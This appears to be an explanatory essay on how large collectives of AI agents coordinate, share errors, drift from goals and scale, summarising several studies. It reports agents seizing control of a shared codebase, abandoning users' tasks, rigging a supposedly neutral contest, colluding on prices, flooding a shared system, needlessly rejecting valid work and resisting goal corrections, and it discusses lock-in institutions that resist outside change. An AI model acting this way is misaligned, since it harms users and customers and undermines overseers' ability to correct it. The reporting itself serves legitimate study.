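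Copies of every model quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to fight over the codebase. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how the fighting ended. In some, one agent won by force, shutting the others out. In some, all but one of the agents gave up. Some ended in a truce that all three accepted, and some were never settled.

The models differed greatly. Mythos 5, one of the most capable models in the study, reached a truce in about 118 of its 120 episodes (98%). Sonnet 5 had the next-highest share of truces, according to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's summary of the study. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, with dozens unresolved for each model. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. Occasionally, agents became passive: they stopped escalating and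 yielded to a rival.

Greater capability did not simply make the agents more peaceful. Anthropic notes that the Mythos models often shut the other agents out before resolving the conflict, because a more capable agent can also use force sooner. Some of their truces began when one agent had full control and then gave it up.

The experiment shows that identical weights don't guarantee shared goals, since a few lines of instructions set the copies against one another. It doesn't show how often this would happen in a real firm, because the researchers chose instructions that could not all be followed. But large organisations often give conflicting instructions. A finance department may tell its agents to cut the cost of customer support while the support department tells its own to answer every call within a minute.

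A truce between copies can also leave some users without the work they asked for. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best, and the losers handed the codebase to the winner, abandoning their own users' tasks. One agent, assigned to translate the software into Rust, looked for measures that the others would accept as neutral but that would probably favour Rust. In many of the other truces, the agents explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene, which left the decision to someone with the authority to make it.

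### Four copies with different facts

Members of a group who share a goal can still fail if each knows something different. Psychologists study this with *hidden profiles*, decisions in which the facts everyone knows favour a poor choice and the facts that would correct it are scattered among the members. Suppose a committee of four must choose between two job applicants, Ada and Ben. Ada has four strengths, and each member knows about a different one. Ben has two, and everyone knows about both. Every member therefore arrives preferring Ben by two strengths to one, although Ada would win by four to two if they pooled what they knew.

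In a classic 1985 experiment, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose a student president from three candidates. Most groups picked the best candidate when every member had read all the information, but most picked someone else when the researchers divided the same information so that the best candidate looked weaker to each member. The students talked mostly about what they all knew, so the discussion did little to correct their first impressions.

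Anthropic gave groups of four agents similar decisions about hiring, investment and buying property. The agents discussed two options and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

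All four members wanted the best option, so quarrelling wasn't the cause. For the group to succeed, one agent had to recognise the importance of a fact only it knew, and the other three had to give that fact enough weight to abandon an apparent consensus. Anthropic says that human groups fail in the same way, when members don't mention facts that only they know or don't press them once a consensus has formed. The students and the agents had different tasks, so comparing their scores doesn't show which group was better at pooling information.

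A company using agents can fix this by putting all four sets of notes into one agent's context, which a committee cannot do. That should work whenever the relevant facts fit, and it would have made the four-agent groups unnecessary here. It is less useful for a collective of thousands, which needs many members partly because no single context could hold everything they know.

Training agents to believe a lone dissenter more readily would also make them easier to mislead. In a separate test, Anthropic had an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using overlapping reports from four scripted sources. One source lied at a fixed rate, and the agent wasn't warned that any of them might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. An agent that trusts everyone will fail this test, but distrusting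 everyone would make it fail the hidden profile. Human institutions handle this conflict with specific rules. Courts, for instance, give less weight to testimony from people with a stake in the case but protect a lone witness. The agents had no such rules and no record of who had been honest before.

### When copies make the same choice

Copies that agree too easily can cause trouble even when none of them is lying or hiding anything. Anthropic found that agents with similar contexts often made identical choices even when they had an enormous range of options. In an early version of an experiment on building a computer game, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in a shared code store) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop where the agents could choose any subject, several called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission",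 in more than one run. When another group had to create something impressive, over half the agents built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects hit similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

Duplicate story titles are harmless, but the same tendency can be damaging when agents share a limited resource. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents flooded the system with automated requests, as often as 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted only 117 jobs. One agent using this tactic would have had little effect on the others, but the system became nearly unusable because all of them used it.

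The iterated prisoner's dilemma is a repeated game in which each player gains by cheating but everybody does better if nobody cheats. In Anthropic's version, the agents could talk to one another and all settled on the same strategy, but they then all cheated at the same moment, which sharply reduced everyone's reward. Thinking alike could help copies cooperate, because a copy that reasons its way to cooperation can expect the others to do the same, but here it led them all to make the worse choice.

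Agents in a pricing game increased their profits by coordinating. Three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale cost, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. The sellers gained at their customers' expense, so a regulator would consider the outcome a failure.

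Whether similarity helps therefore depends on the task. If 30 agents had needed to meet on one branch without communicating, having 18 choose the same name would have helped. Similarity becomes a problem when agents need to explore different ideas, take turns with a shared resource or catch one another's mistakes. Anthropic expects real-world agents to vary more than these did, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude.

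### Do different models make different mistakes?

If similarity is the problem, a collective could mix models from several companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much variety this would bring in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions both had got wrong, because two good models will agree on most questions simply by being right.

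On the smaller leaderboard, each question had three wrong answers, so two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. When both models in a pair were wrong, they agreed 60% of the time on average. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture shared more mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

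Some of this agreement may have ordinary causes. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. If the answer key contains a mistake, accurate models will all give the correct answer, and the study will count it as a shared error. But Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in a third test, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. This test had no answer key, so they compared the models' ratings with people's.

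Shared mistakes weaken the common practice of having one model check another's work. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. When a judge had given the same wrong answer as the model it was judging, it marked that answer as correct. In a collective of copies, where the checker and the worker have the same weights, the problem would probably be at least as bad.

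Shared judgements can also affect people outside the collective. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If every employer had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of them may have been poor candidates whom accurate employers would also have rejected. But an applicant whom the models misjudged would have had fewer chances of finding an employer who disagreed.

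Models also produce similar answers when there is no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers fell into just two main clusters, in which time was a river or a weaver. They saw this as a long-term threat to human creativity and argued that developers would have to change how they train models.

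Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models. They found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, whereas Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters. The river appeared in 80.5% of their 750 answers and the weaver in 13.6%. Other answers compared time to a sculptor, a pickpocket or a glacier. In a set of answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% mentioned weaving. Of the 12 topics they tried, time also produced some of the least varied answers, so it is a poor example of how models write in general.

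Their other objection is to how *Artificial Hivemind* judged similarity. The paper scored how close two texts were in meaning and treated 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Its baseline was answers to unrelated questions, which naturally score close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs also passed 0.8. Some of the apparent sameness therefore comes from answering the same question. The pairs that *Artificial Hivemind* tested for convergence still passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the effect is smaller but remains.

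For a machine collective, the disagreement about clusters matters less than the river's 80.5% share, which Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute. They also found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers, so whoever runs a collective could get some variety just by giving its members different instructions. Neither study collected answers from people, but Kim and colleagues cite one by Wenger and Kenett that did, in which models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than people's.

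### How many opinions a thousand copies are worth

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the classic argument for large groups in 1785. His jury theorem covers votes on a question with one right answer and one wrong one. If each voter is right more than half the time and voters make their mistakes independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 65% of the time, in a group of 11 about 75% and in a group of 101 about 98%.

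The theorem also implies that when voters are more often wrong than right, a majority vote is less accurate than a single voter. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote among 101 of them is right about 2% of the time. This helps explain the results on hidden profiles, where each member's own facts favoured the wrong option. Unless discussion changes enough minds, voting makes the group more likely to choose that option.

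Independence is the harder condition for copies to meet. If 101 copies always give the same answer, their majority is right 60% of the time, as often as one copy. Most groups fall between full independence and complete agreement, and a simple calculation gives the amount of independent judgement they contain. Suppose n members each estimate a quantity, such as next year's sales, and average their estimates. Let σ² be the variance of each member's error, a measure of its typical size, and let r be the correlation between any two members' errors. When r is 0, their errors are unrelated, and when r is 1, they all make the same error.

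1. The variance of the average includes n terms for the members' own errors and n(n − 1) terms for the overlap between pairs, all divided by n². This gives (nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²)/n².
2. That simplifies to σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.
3. If m members were completely independent, the variance of their average would be σ²/m.
4. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent members who would do as well as the actual group: m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

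For 1,000 copies and a correlation of 0.3, this is 1,000/(1 + 999 × 0.3), or about 3.3, so the copies are worth about as much as three or four independent estimates. Adding more copies would barely help, because the result can never exceed 1/r, which here is 3.33.

| Members | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

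The 0.3 is only an illustration. The 60% agreement between models on wrong answers can't go into the formula because it isn't a correlation. The résumé test provides a more suitable number, because Kim and colleagues measured how the models' errors correlated. They estimate a correlation of about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. At that level, 20 models would be worth about 1.5 independent opinions. That figure is probably too low, because the researchers measured every model against the same human ratings, and any quirk in those ratings would look like a mistake that all the models shared.

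Human groups aren't fully independent either. Jurors may read the same newspapers, and the organisation theorist James March modelled firms that suffer because staff adopt the official view too quickly. Still, five people with backgrounds varied enough that their errors had a correlation of only 0.05 would count as 4.2 independent opinions, more than the thousand copies in the example.

The formula applies when members judge the same thing. Correlation doesn't slow a thousand agents that check forty invoices each, because they divide the work and never vote. If one agent in a thousand finds a fault in a program, the whole group can use the discovery, however alike the other 999 are. Correlation matters when the group relies on its members to catch mistakes. If ten agents check every invoice and all ten misread the same clause, the group misses the error.

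A collective could protect itself by checking its work against a source that doesn't share its members' habits. A bank statement will show that an invoice total is wrong whichever model read the invoice. A person could also help. If an accountant's errors were no larger than a copy's and unrelated to the copies' errors, adding her estimate to the thousand copies' estimates, with the right weight, would raise the total from the equivalent of 3.3 independent opinions to 4.3, which no number of extra copies could do.

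## Do machine collectives keep their goals without drifting?

Even a collective whose members agree and catch one another's mistakes could gradually come to pursue goals its makers never intended. This *goal drift* is familiar in human organisations. For example, a charity may end up serving its donors, or a regulator may end up serving the industry it regulates. The argument's third premise is that machines avoid the problem because their goals stay fixed.

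### The case for permanent goals

The fullest defence of this premise is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and the same Shulman who wrote about superorganisms. They argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a chosen goal for at least millions of years, but they say little about how likely this is. Such permanence is one form of *lock-in*, which they define as a sharp fall in uncertainty about how an important feature of the long-term future will turn out. The term can also mean a state in which nobody inside or outside an institution can change its goals or rules.

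No state has kept its goals for nearly that long, but they think the usual causes of change could disappear. Software doesn't age, so it need not be replaced by successors with different ideas, as leaders are when they die. Soldiers may join a coup, but automated forces that shared the regime's goals would not. They admit that death may matter less than people assume, citing an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

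The proposal works roughly as follows.

1. The founders store their goals in a digital mind, which can judge situations that a written charter doesn't mention.
2. They keep copies of that mind in many places and repair any that become damaged.
3. They build working systems that pursue the stored goals.
4. They test these systems regularly and restore an earlier version of any whose goals have changed.
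5. The institution becomes powerful enough to stop outsiders from overthrowing it.

Repairing damaged copies is the easiest part, because engineers already know how to do it. A computer stores everything as bits, each either 0 or 1, and a hardware fault can flip one. Suppose the institution keeps three copies of a file, and each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of being flipped in a year. Once a year, the institution compares the copies, and where they disagree, it accepts the value that two of them share and corrects the third.

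1. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies have corrupted the same bit.
2. The chance that two particular copies both do so is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻¹².
3. Three copies make three possible pairs, so the majority is wrong about 3 × 10⁻¹² of the time, or three times in a trillion.

In a file of a trillion bits, a single copy would pick up about a million errors in a year, while taking the majority of three copies would leave about three. With seven copies, at least four would have to fail on the same bit in the same year to produce an error, so the chance of any error in the file over a million years would be about 1 in 29,000.

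The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. If a faulty software update had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the same bit in every copy, voting would fail about once in a million times, however many copies there were. Forethought recognises this problem for physical accidents, such as a meteor that destroys a whole computer, and proposes spreading the copies around the world. But a bad update could still reach every site.

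Error correction also doesn't prevent changes that come from learning. An AGI that runs an institution has to learn new facts and adjust its methods. New experiences might shift its goals unless they are separate from the rest of its thinking. Hanson raised the same objection to superorganisms.

Finnveden and his co-authors suggest several remedies. For an important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy that has had no chance to drift, and tell it only what it needs to know. It could reset routine workers often, as Shulman had proposed for emulations, and have less experienced systems supervise those that need long experience. If drift is random, many systems with slightly different backgrounds could vote on the decision, but a vote won't help if the same experience has moved most of them in the same direction. An extremely cautious institution could keep its systems away from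 any ideas that might change their values, and even halt technological progress.

Forethought considers the arguments about storing goals and resisting outsiders solid, but is less certain of those about alignment and drift. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, and nobody yet knows how to do this reliably for advanced systems. In the paper, Forethought says it is more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to, but concedes that it can't rule out every source of drift. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, called his own treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century"*.

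### Why fixed weights don't fix behaviour

The agents that companies use today already have the easy part of this scheme, since their weights stay the same between updates. But their behaviour also depends on a context that changes with every step, and other agents add to it through messages and shared files. When a company replaces the model, the new one may interpret the same instructions differently.

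Dividing work among agents can also cause drift. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines goal drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal. This can happen in a group when an agent prioritizes its own role. A common example is a checking agent that rejects results that already meet the task's requirements because it puts too much weight on approving only answers that are beyond doubt. In a group checking invoices, this agent would keep sending back correct work, even though it was doing its assigned job very thoroughly.

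### Fund managers under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift in agents that managed a portfolio for an imaginary firm. They gave each agent one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock was good for either emissions or profit, but not both. Over 30 simulated quarters, news articles and emails pushed the agent towards the opposite goal without directly telling it to switch. The researchers found that appeals to helpfulness, such as an email explaining that higher returns would help a pension fund, worked better than blunt demands.

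They scored drift from 0 to 1 by comparing each agent's behaviour under pressure with the same model's behaviour without it. If an agent put 80% of its budget into the right stocks without pressure but only 60% under pressure, its score was 0.2. They tested four models from 2024, with 20 variations of each scenario.

When the instructions simply stated the goal, every model drifted. Scores ran from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents whose goal was to cut emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents whose goal was to maximise profit. Telling agents that this was their "one and only goal" removed most of the drift.

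Agents found it harder to change goals at the right moment. In another test, they had to make money until the fund met a target, then return to their main goal of cutting emissions. The longer they had spent making money, the worse most of them did afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still kept to its goal almost perfectly after 64, when its context held more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Agents drifted more through inaction than action, often failing to sell the polluting stocks they already owned.

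Arike and colleagues then tried to find the cause of the drift. It fell sharply when they replaced the money-making phase with filler of the same length, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main problem. When they filled that phase with examples of the agent giving nonsense replies, drift grew with the number of examples. They suspect that agents imitate their own earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

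Newer models do much better on the original test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated it with models including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over 30 steps. Each model then took over a run partway through, after GPT-4o mini had already drifted. The instructions were still to maximise profit, but the history contained many decisions that did the opposite. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. Models that reasoned at length before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

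Agents in a collective constantly hand work to one another, and a company that upgrades its model usually keeps the old files. A better model may therefore inherit its predecessor's drift. Clearing the history would prevent this, but it would also erase what the earlier agent had learned.

When Menon and colleagues repeated the handover in a simulated emergency department, most models recovered well, so inherited drift depends heavily on the task. Both studies gave agents a choice between two goals with a fairly clear right answer, whereas real work involves vaguer trade-offs. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may be harder to mislead. The improvement between the two studies is good evidence that developers can reduce drift, but a million-year plan would work only if drift stayed close to zero in situations nobody has tested.

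### Conventions that nobody chose

A group can develop preferences that none of its members had at the start. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. Two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from the same list of ten. They gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't, and each agent could see the results of its last five games. The agents didn't know they belonged to a group, but with three of the four models tested, the whole group settled on one letter by about the 15th round. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

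Some letters won much more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. In one version, agents running on Llama 3.1 could choose only Q or M. They chose M 50.8% of the time in their first game, which is not significantly different from half, and 56.3% of the time by their third.

The bias came from how agents responded to failure, which meant choosing a different option from their partner. Agents that failed with M, switched to Q and failed again went back to M 85% of the time. When the order was reversed, agents went back to Q only 45% of the time. As more agents chose M, others became more likely to succeed with it, so the difference grew into a group convention. Testing the agents separately before the game would not have revealed the bias.

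The conventions lasted until Ashery and colleagues added agents that always played the other letter. With Llama 3, one such agent in a group of 48, or 2%, was enough to overturn the weaker convention. With Llama 2, overturning one convention took 67% of the group. Earlier experiments with people had found a threshold of about 25%.

Critics object that such behaviour could be data leakage, in which a model repeats what it read in training. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues accept that more work is needed. A model that had read about naming games might know that groups usually reach agreement, but that wouldn't obviously lead it to prefer M to Q.

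Agreeing on a letter is different from keeping a goal, and the rules rewarded agents for matching. But agents that work together may also develop shared habits about which complaints are urgent or how much checking is enough. A slight bias in those habits could take a collective away from its purpose even if every member's instructions stayed the same.

### How long human institutions last

Human institutions are a fairly easy standard to beat. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, found that only half of constitutions last more than 19 years. The publisher's description of the book gives nine years, but Elkins's university repeats the figure of 19 in *Government Professor Launches Google Constitutions Website at U.N. General Assembly* (2013). In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), the same researchers identify ambitious leaders as a principal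 threat to constitutions and find that wars and other crises also destabilise them.

Companies disappear even sooner. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. About half of any group disappeared within ten years, and an old company was roughly as likely as a young one to disappear within the next year. If the number halved every decade, about one company in a thousand would last a century, although the researchers note that very long-lived companies may be more common than a constant rate implies.

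These figures don't measure goal drift directly. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1% of the companies' "deaths", and bankruptcy for 4.5%. A bakery chain may go on selling the same bread after a competitor buys it. A country can replace its constitution while its courts and ministries carry on much as before. It can also keep the same text for a century while judges change what it means.

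### Drift and deliberate revision

An organisation can also survive by changing its purpose. Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio. In 1955 a large trial showed that Jonas Salk's vaccine worked, and the foundation began to run out of work. Rather than close it, its leaders changed its focus to birth defects in 1958. The organisation, now called the March of Dimes, still works on the health of mothers and babies.

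The foundation revised its goal deliberately. People with the authority to change it announced their decision, so donors who disagreed could stop giving. The foundation would have drifted if its staff had instead spent a little more each year on fundraising dinners until no money was left for research. Someone who looked only at the accounts might not be able to tell which had happened.

Agents also need to tell corrections from temptations, because an owner who wants no drift usually still wants to be able to change the goal. Menon and colleagues tested this by letting an agent pursue profit for 15 steps and then rewriting its original instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, although the version of Sonnet that reasons at length usually switched. No message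 announced the change, so the models that failed may not have noticed it. Their history was all about pursuing profit, and an agent that relies on its history will resist corrections as well as temptations.

### What fixity costs

A group that holds firmly to its current views may also stop learning. The classic demonstration is a simulation in James March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), which deals with beliefs rather than goals. The simulated organisation has an official code, a set of beliefs about the world that its members learn and help to improve over repeated rounds. The world consists of 30 facts, each either 1 or −1. The 50 members start with random beliefs about these facts, some of them blank, and the code starts blank.

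1. Wherever a member's belief differs from the code, the member adopts the code's view with a fixed probability.
2. The code moves towards the majority view of the members whose beliefs are more accurate than its own.
3. The rounds continue until the members and the code agree, at which point learning stops.

If members adopt the code's view with a probability of 0.9 each round, a dissenting belief has a 0.1% chance of surviving three rounds, compared with 73% if the probability is 0.1. Fast learners therefore abandon correct but unusual beliefs before the code can pick them up, and an organisation of slow learners ends up knowing more. AcaWiki's *Exploration and exploitation in organizational learning* quotes March as saying that the code "can learn only from individuals who deviate from it".

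A mixture of fast and slow learners also does well. According to a blogger's notes, *Exploration and Exploitation, J. G. March, Organization Science* (2015), the slow learners produce most of the gains, but the fast learners receive most of the benefit. This makes slow learners hard to keep, because each would be better off learning faster.

Staff turnover can have a similar effect. New recruits know less on average than the people they replace, but they disagree with the code more often. Turnover reduces what the organisation knows when members learn slowly, but a moderate amount increases it when they learn quickly. Turnover matters most when the facts keep changing, because an organisation whose members all agree with an outdated code has nobody left to correct it. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, a later simulation based on March's, also found that low levels of turnover helped.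 March's model leaves out the practical skills that departing workers take with them, as happened at Lockheed.

A collective whose copies all read the same updated instructions overnight is close to March's worst case of very fast learners and no turnover. Those same shared updates would let a hospital network correct a dangerous dose everywhere at once. As a compromise, an operator could send urgent corrections to every copy but let some copies keep different working methods for longer.

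David Lazer and Allan Friedman found a related problem with fast communication in a 2007 simulation. They had 100 simulated agents search for solutions to a complex problem. Many of the possible solutions were far from the best, yet no small change would improve them. Each agent copied its most successful contact if that contact was doing better, and otherwise tried a small change of its own. When every agent could see all the others' solutions, the group improved quickly, then got stuck because they had all copied the same fairly good one. When each agent had only a few contacts, the group improved more slowly but eventually found better solutions.

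People don't always behave like this. In a 2012 experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, groups of 16 people did better when their networks spread information efficiently, even on a problem designed to favour slower networks. It's unclear whether AI agents would behave more like the people or the simulation, but the naming game results suggest they would be closer to the simulation. After an initial success, the Llama 3.1 agents repeated their choice 99.4% of the time, so they explored very little.

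### When stability preserves a mistake

Preventing drift is harmful when the original goal was wrong, or has become wrong, and every check compares the agents' behaviour with that goal. For example, Menon and colleagues simulated an emergency department where agents were instructed to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while other messages urged them to treat the sickest first. Critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step. Most of the newer models kept to their instructions, which the researchers counted as resistance to drift.

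If a real hospital gave its nurses this rule, some would probably resign and others would quietly ignore it. Managers would call this disobedience, but it would save lives and might force them to reconsider the rule. A collective of perfectly stable agents would lack this protection unless its designers built in another way to challenge rules.

Forethought suggests that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that its founders had approved, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. That would prevent drift but allow deliberate revision. However, somebody would have to recognise that the goal was mistaken and have the power to call the vote. The copies enforcing the rule would be poorly suited to this if they had all learned to judge their work by that goal. Anyone able to correct the goal could also corrupt it, so the founders would have to decide whom to trust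 with that power long before they knew what would need correcting.

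## How much does coordination slow down a large group of agents?

A company can start a thousand copies of an agent as easily as one, but they rarely finish a job a thousand times faster. Some parts of a job are too connected to split up. The agents also have to tell one another what they have done, wait for one another's results and fix the problems caused when two of them change the same file. The group's *coordination overhead* is the time and computation this takes.

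### Work that only one agent can do

Suppose a tax review would take one agent 100 hours. It would spend 95 of those hours checking invoices, work that any number of agents could share. It would spend the other five working out which rule applies and writing the final report, and extra agents couldn't speed this up. A thousand agents would check the invoices in under six minutes, but the whole review would still take just over five hours. The group would be about 20 times as fast as one agent.

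In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl described this limit for computers with several processors. If p is the share of the work that a group can divide and n is the number of members, Amdahl's law is:

speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/n)

The denominator is the group's completion time as a fraction of the time one member would need. The indivisible part of the work, 1 − p, takes the same time for any group size, while the divisible part shrinks from p to p/n. The speed-up therefore can't exceed 1/(1 − p), however large n gets.

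| Agents | 50% divisible | 95% divisible | 99% divisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 50.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 19.6 | 91.0 |

The 99% column matches the figures for a correlation of 0.01 in the earlier table of independent opinions, because replacing r with 1 − p in that table's formula gives the formula used here.

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested the law on teams of one to five agents. They gave each team 20 small programming jobs, assigned to specific agents in advance. When 18 of the jobs were independent, teams typically worked about 2.2 times as fast as one agent, significantly below the law's limit. Most of the shortfall came from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, while teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the limit. When 16 of the jobs depended on one another, extra agents made teams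 almost no faster. In another experiment, the agents chose their own jobs and ran into problems familiar from computer networks, such as making conflicting changes and waiting for slow members.

Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. A company with a thousand agents may prefer to give them a bigger job, such as checking ten years of invoices instead of one. This is the idea behind Gustafson's law, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) presents as the counterpoint to Amdahl's. In the paper's model, the part of a project that can't be split among agents consists of new decisions that a person has to make. Agents can therefore take on far more routine work, but they can't finish a novel project much sooner. A collective that made the decisions itself would avoid waiting for a person, but it would still have to make some of them one after another.

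### Links between members

Amdahl's law is optimistic because it leaves out the time agents spend coordinating. In a group of n agents, each might have to coordinate with n − 1 others, which gives n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. A group of 10 has 45 possible pairs, and a group of 1,000 has 499,500.

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, saw coordination slow down human teams. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which programmers now call Brooks's law. Newcomers have to learn about the project from colleagues who would otherwise be working on it, and each newcomer adds more lines of communication. A new copy of an AI agent already knows the programming language, but it still has to find out what the others have built and why.

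A group of agents can become too large. Suppose each agent in the tax review also has to spend one minute coordinating with every other agent.

1. The time needed, in hours, is 5 + 95/n + (n − 1)/60.
2. With 76 agents, this is 5 + 1.25 + 1.25, or 7.5 hours, which is 13 times faster than one agent.
3. With 1,000 agents, it is 5 + 0.1 + 16.65, or about 21.7 hours, which is less than five times faster.

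In this example, the job finishes fastest with about 76 agents, and each agent beyond that delays it. The one-minute figure is invented, but any fixed amount of time per colleague produces a size beyond which adding agents slows the job.

Hierarchy is the usual remedy. If every agent except the top one reports to exactly one manager, a group of 1,000 has 999 links. If each manager has ten subordinates, no agent deals with more than 11 others. At a minute each, the review would take about 5.3 hours, close to the best that Amdahl's law allows. However, a message from one worker to another may have to pass through five managers, each of which summarises it and may drop details, as happens in repeated compaction.

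Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for Brooks's effect in teams of up to 32 agents that built web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. The number of tokens used per agent fell until teams had about eight members, then rose. It fell partly because each member of a larger team has less of the job to do. The later rise suggests that members were repeating one another's work or creating more work. Token counts don't measure quality or time, so eight isn't necessarily the size at which a team produces the best software or finishes soonest.

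Brooks recommended organising programmers like a surgical team, in which a few specialists support one lead. Wu and colleagues built a version for agents, with a coordinator that assigns the work and passes on results. It completed 85.7% of the required functions in five web applications, compared with 82.0% for the coding agent Claude Code, and used about as many tokens. But it took longer, averaging 215 seconds to Claude Code's 160, mainly because of one slow inventory project. Wu and colleagues caution that fewer links don't guarantee a lower total cost.

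### Groups and single agents on the same budget

A group may beat a single agent just because it uses more computation. To remove this advantage, Kim, Gu and colleagues gave groups and single agents the same total computing budget in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They tested 260 combinations of model, task and structure. (This is a different Kim from the one who measured correlated errors.)

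Members of an *independent* group worked alone, and a final step joined their answers together. In a *centralised* group, one agent assigned the work and checked the results. Members of a *decentralised* group debated one another, and a *hybrid* group had a coordinator and some direct discussion.

The effect of using a group depended heavily on how well the task could be divided. In financial analysis, centralised groups scored 63.1% and single agents 34.9%, a relative improvement of 80.8%. One agent could study regulatory news while others read company filings or looked at operations. In Minecraft planning tasks, where each step depends on the one before, independent groups scored 17.0% and single agents 56.8%, a relative fall of 70.0%. Every other group structure also did worse than a single agent on these tasks. To build a stone wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed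 the stone and crafted the wall. A centralised group had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although looking up the recipe was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory.

Across all six sets of tasks, the groups did 0.3% worse than single agents on average. The table gives the average results for each structure. A turn is one round of reasoning and response.

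| Structure | Tasks solved | Turns per task | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The error figures estimate how much extra computation came from failures between agents, so 17.2 doesn't mean that independent groups gave 17 times as many wrong answers. When Kim and colleagues counted failed tasks instead, they put the increase at only 1.1 to 1.3 times. The independent groups also used an unusually poor method of combining answers, pasting them together without comparing them or taking a vote. Voting might have caught more mistakes.

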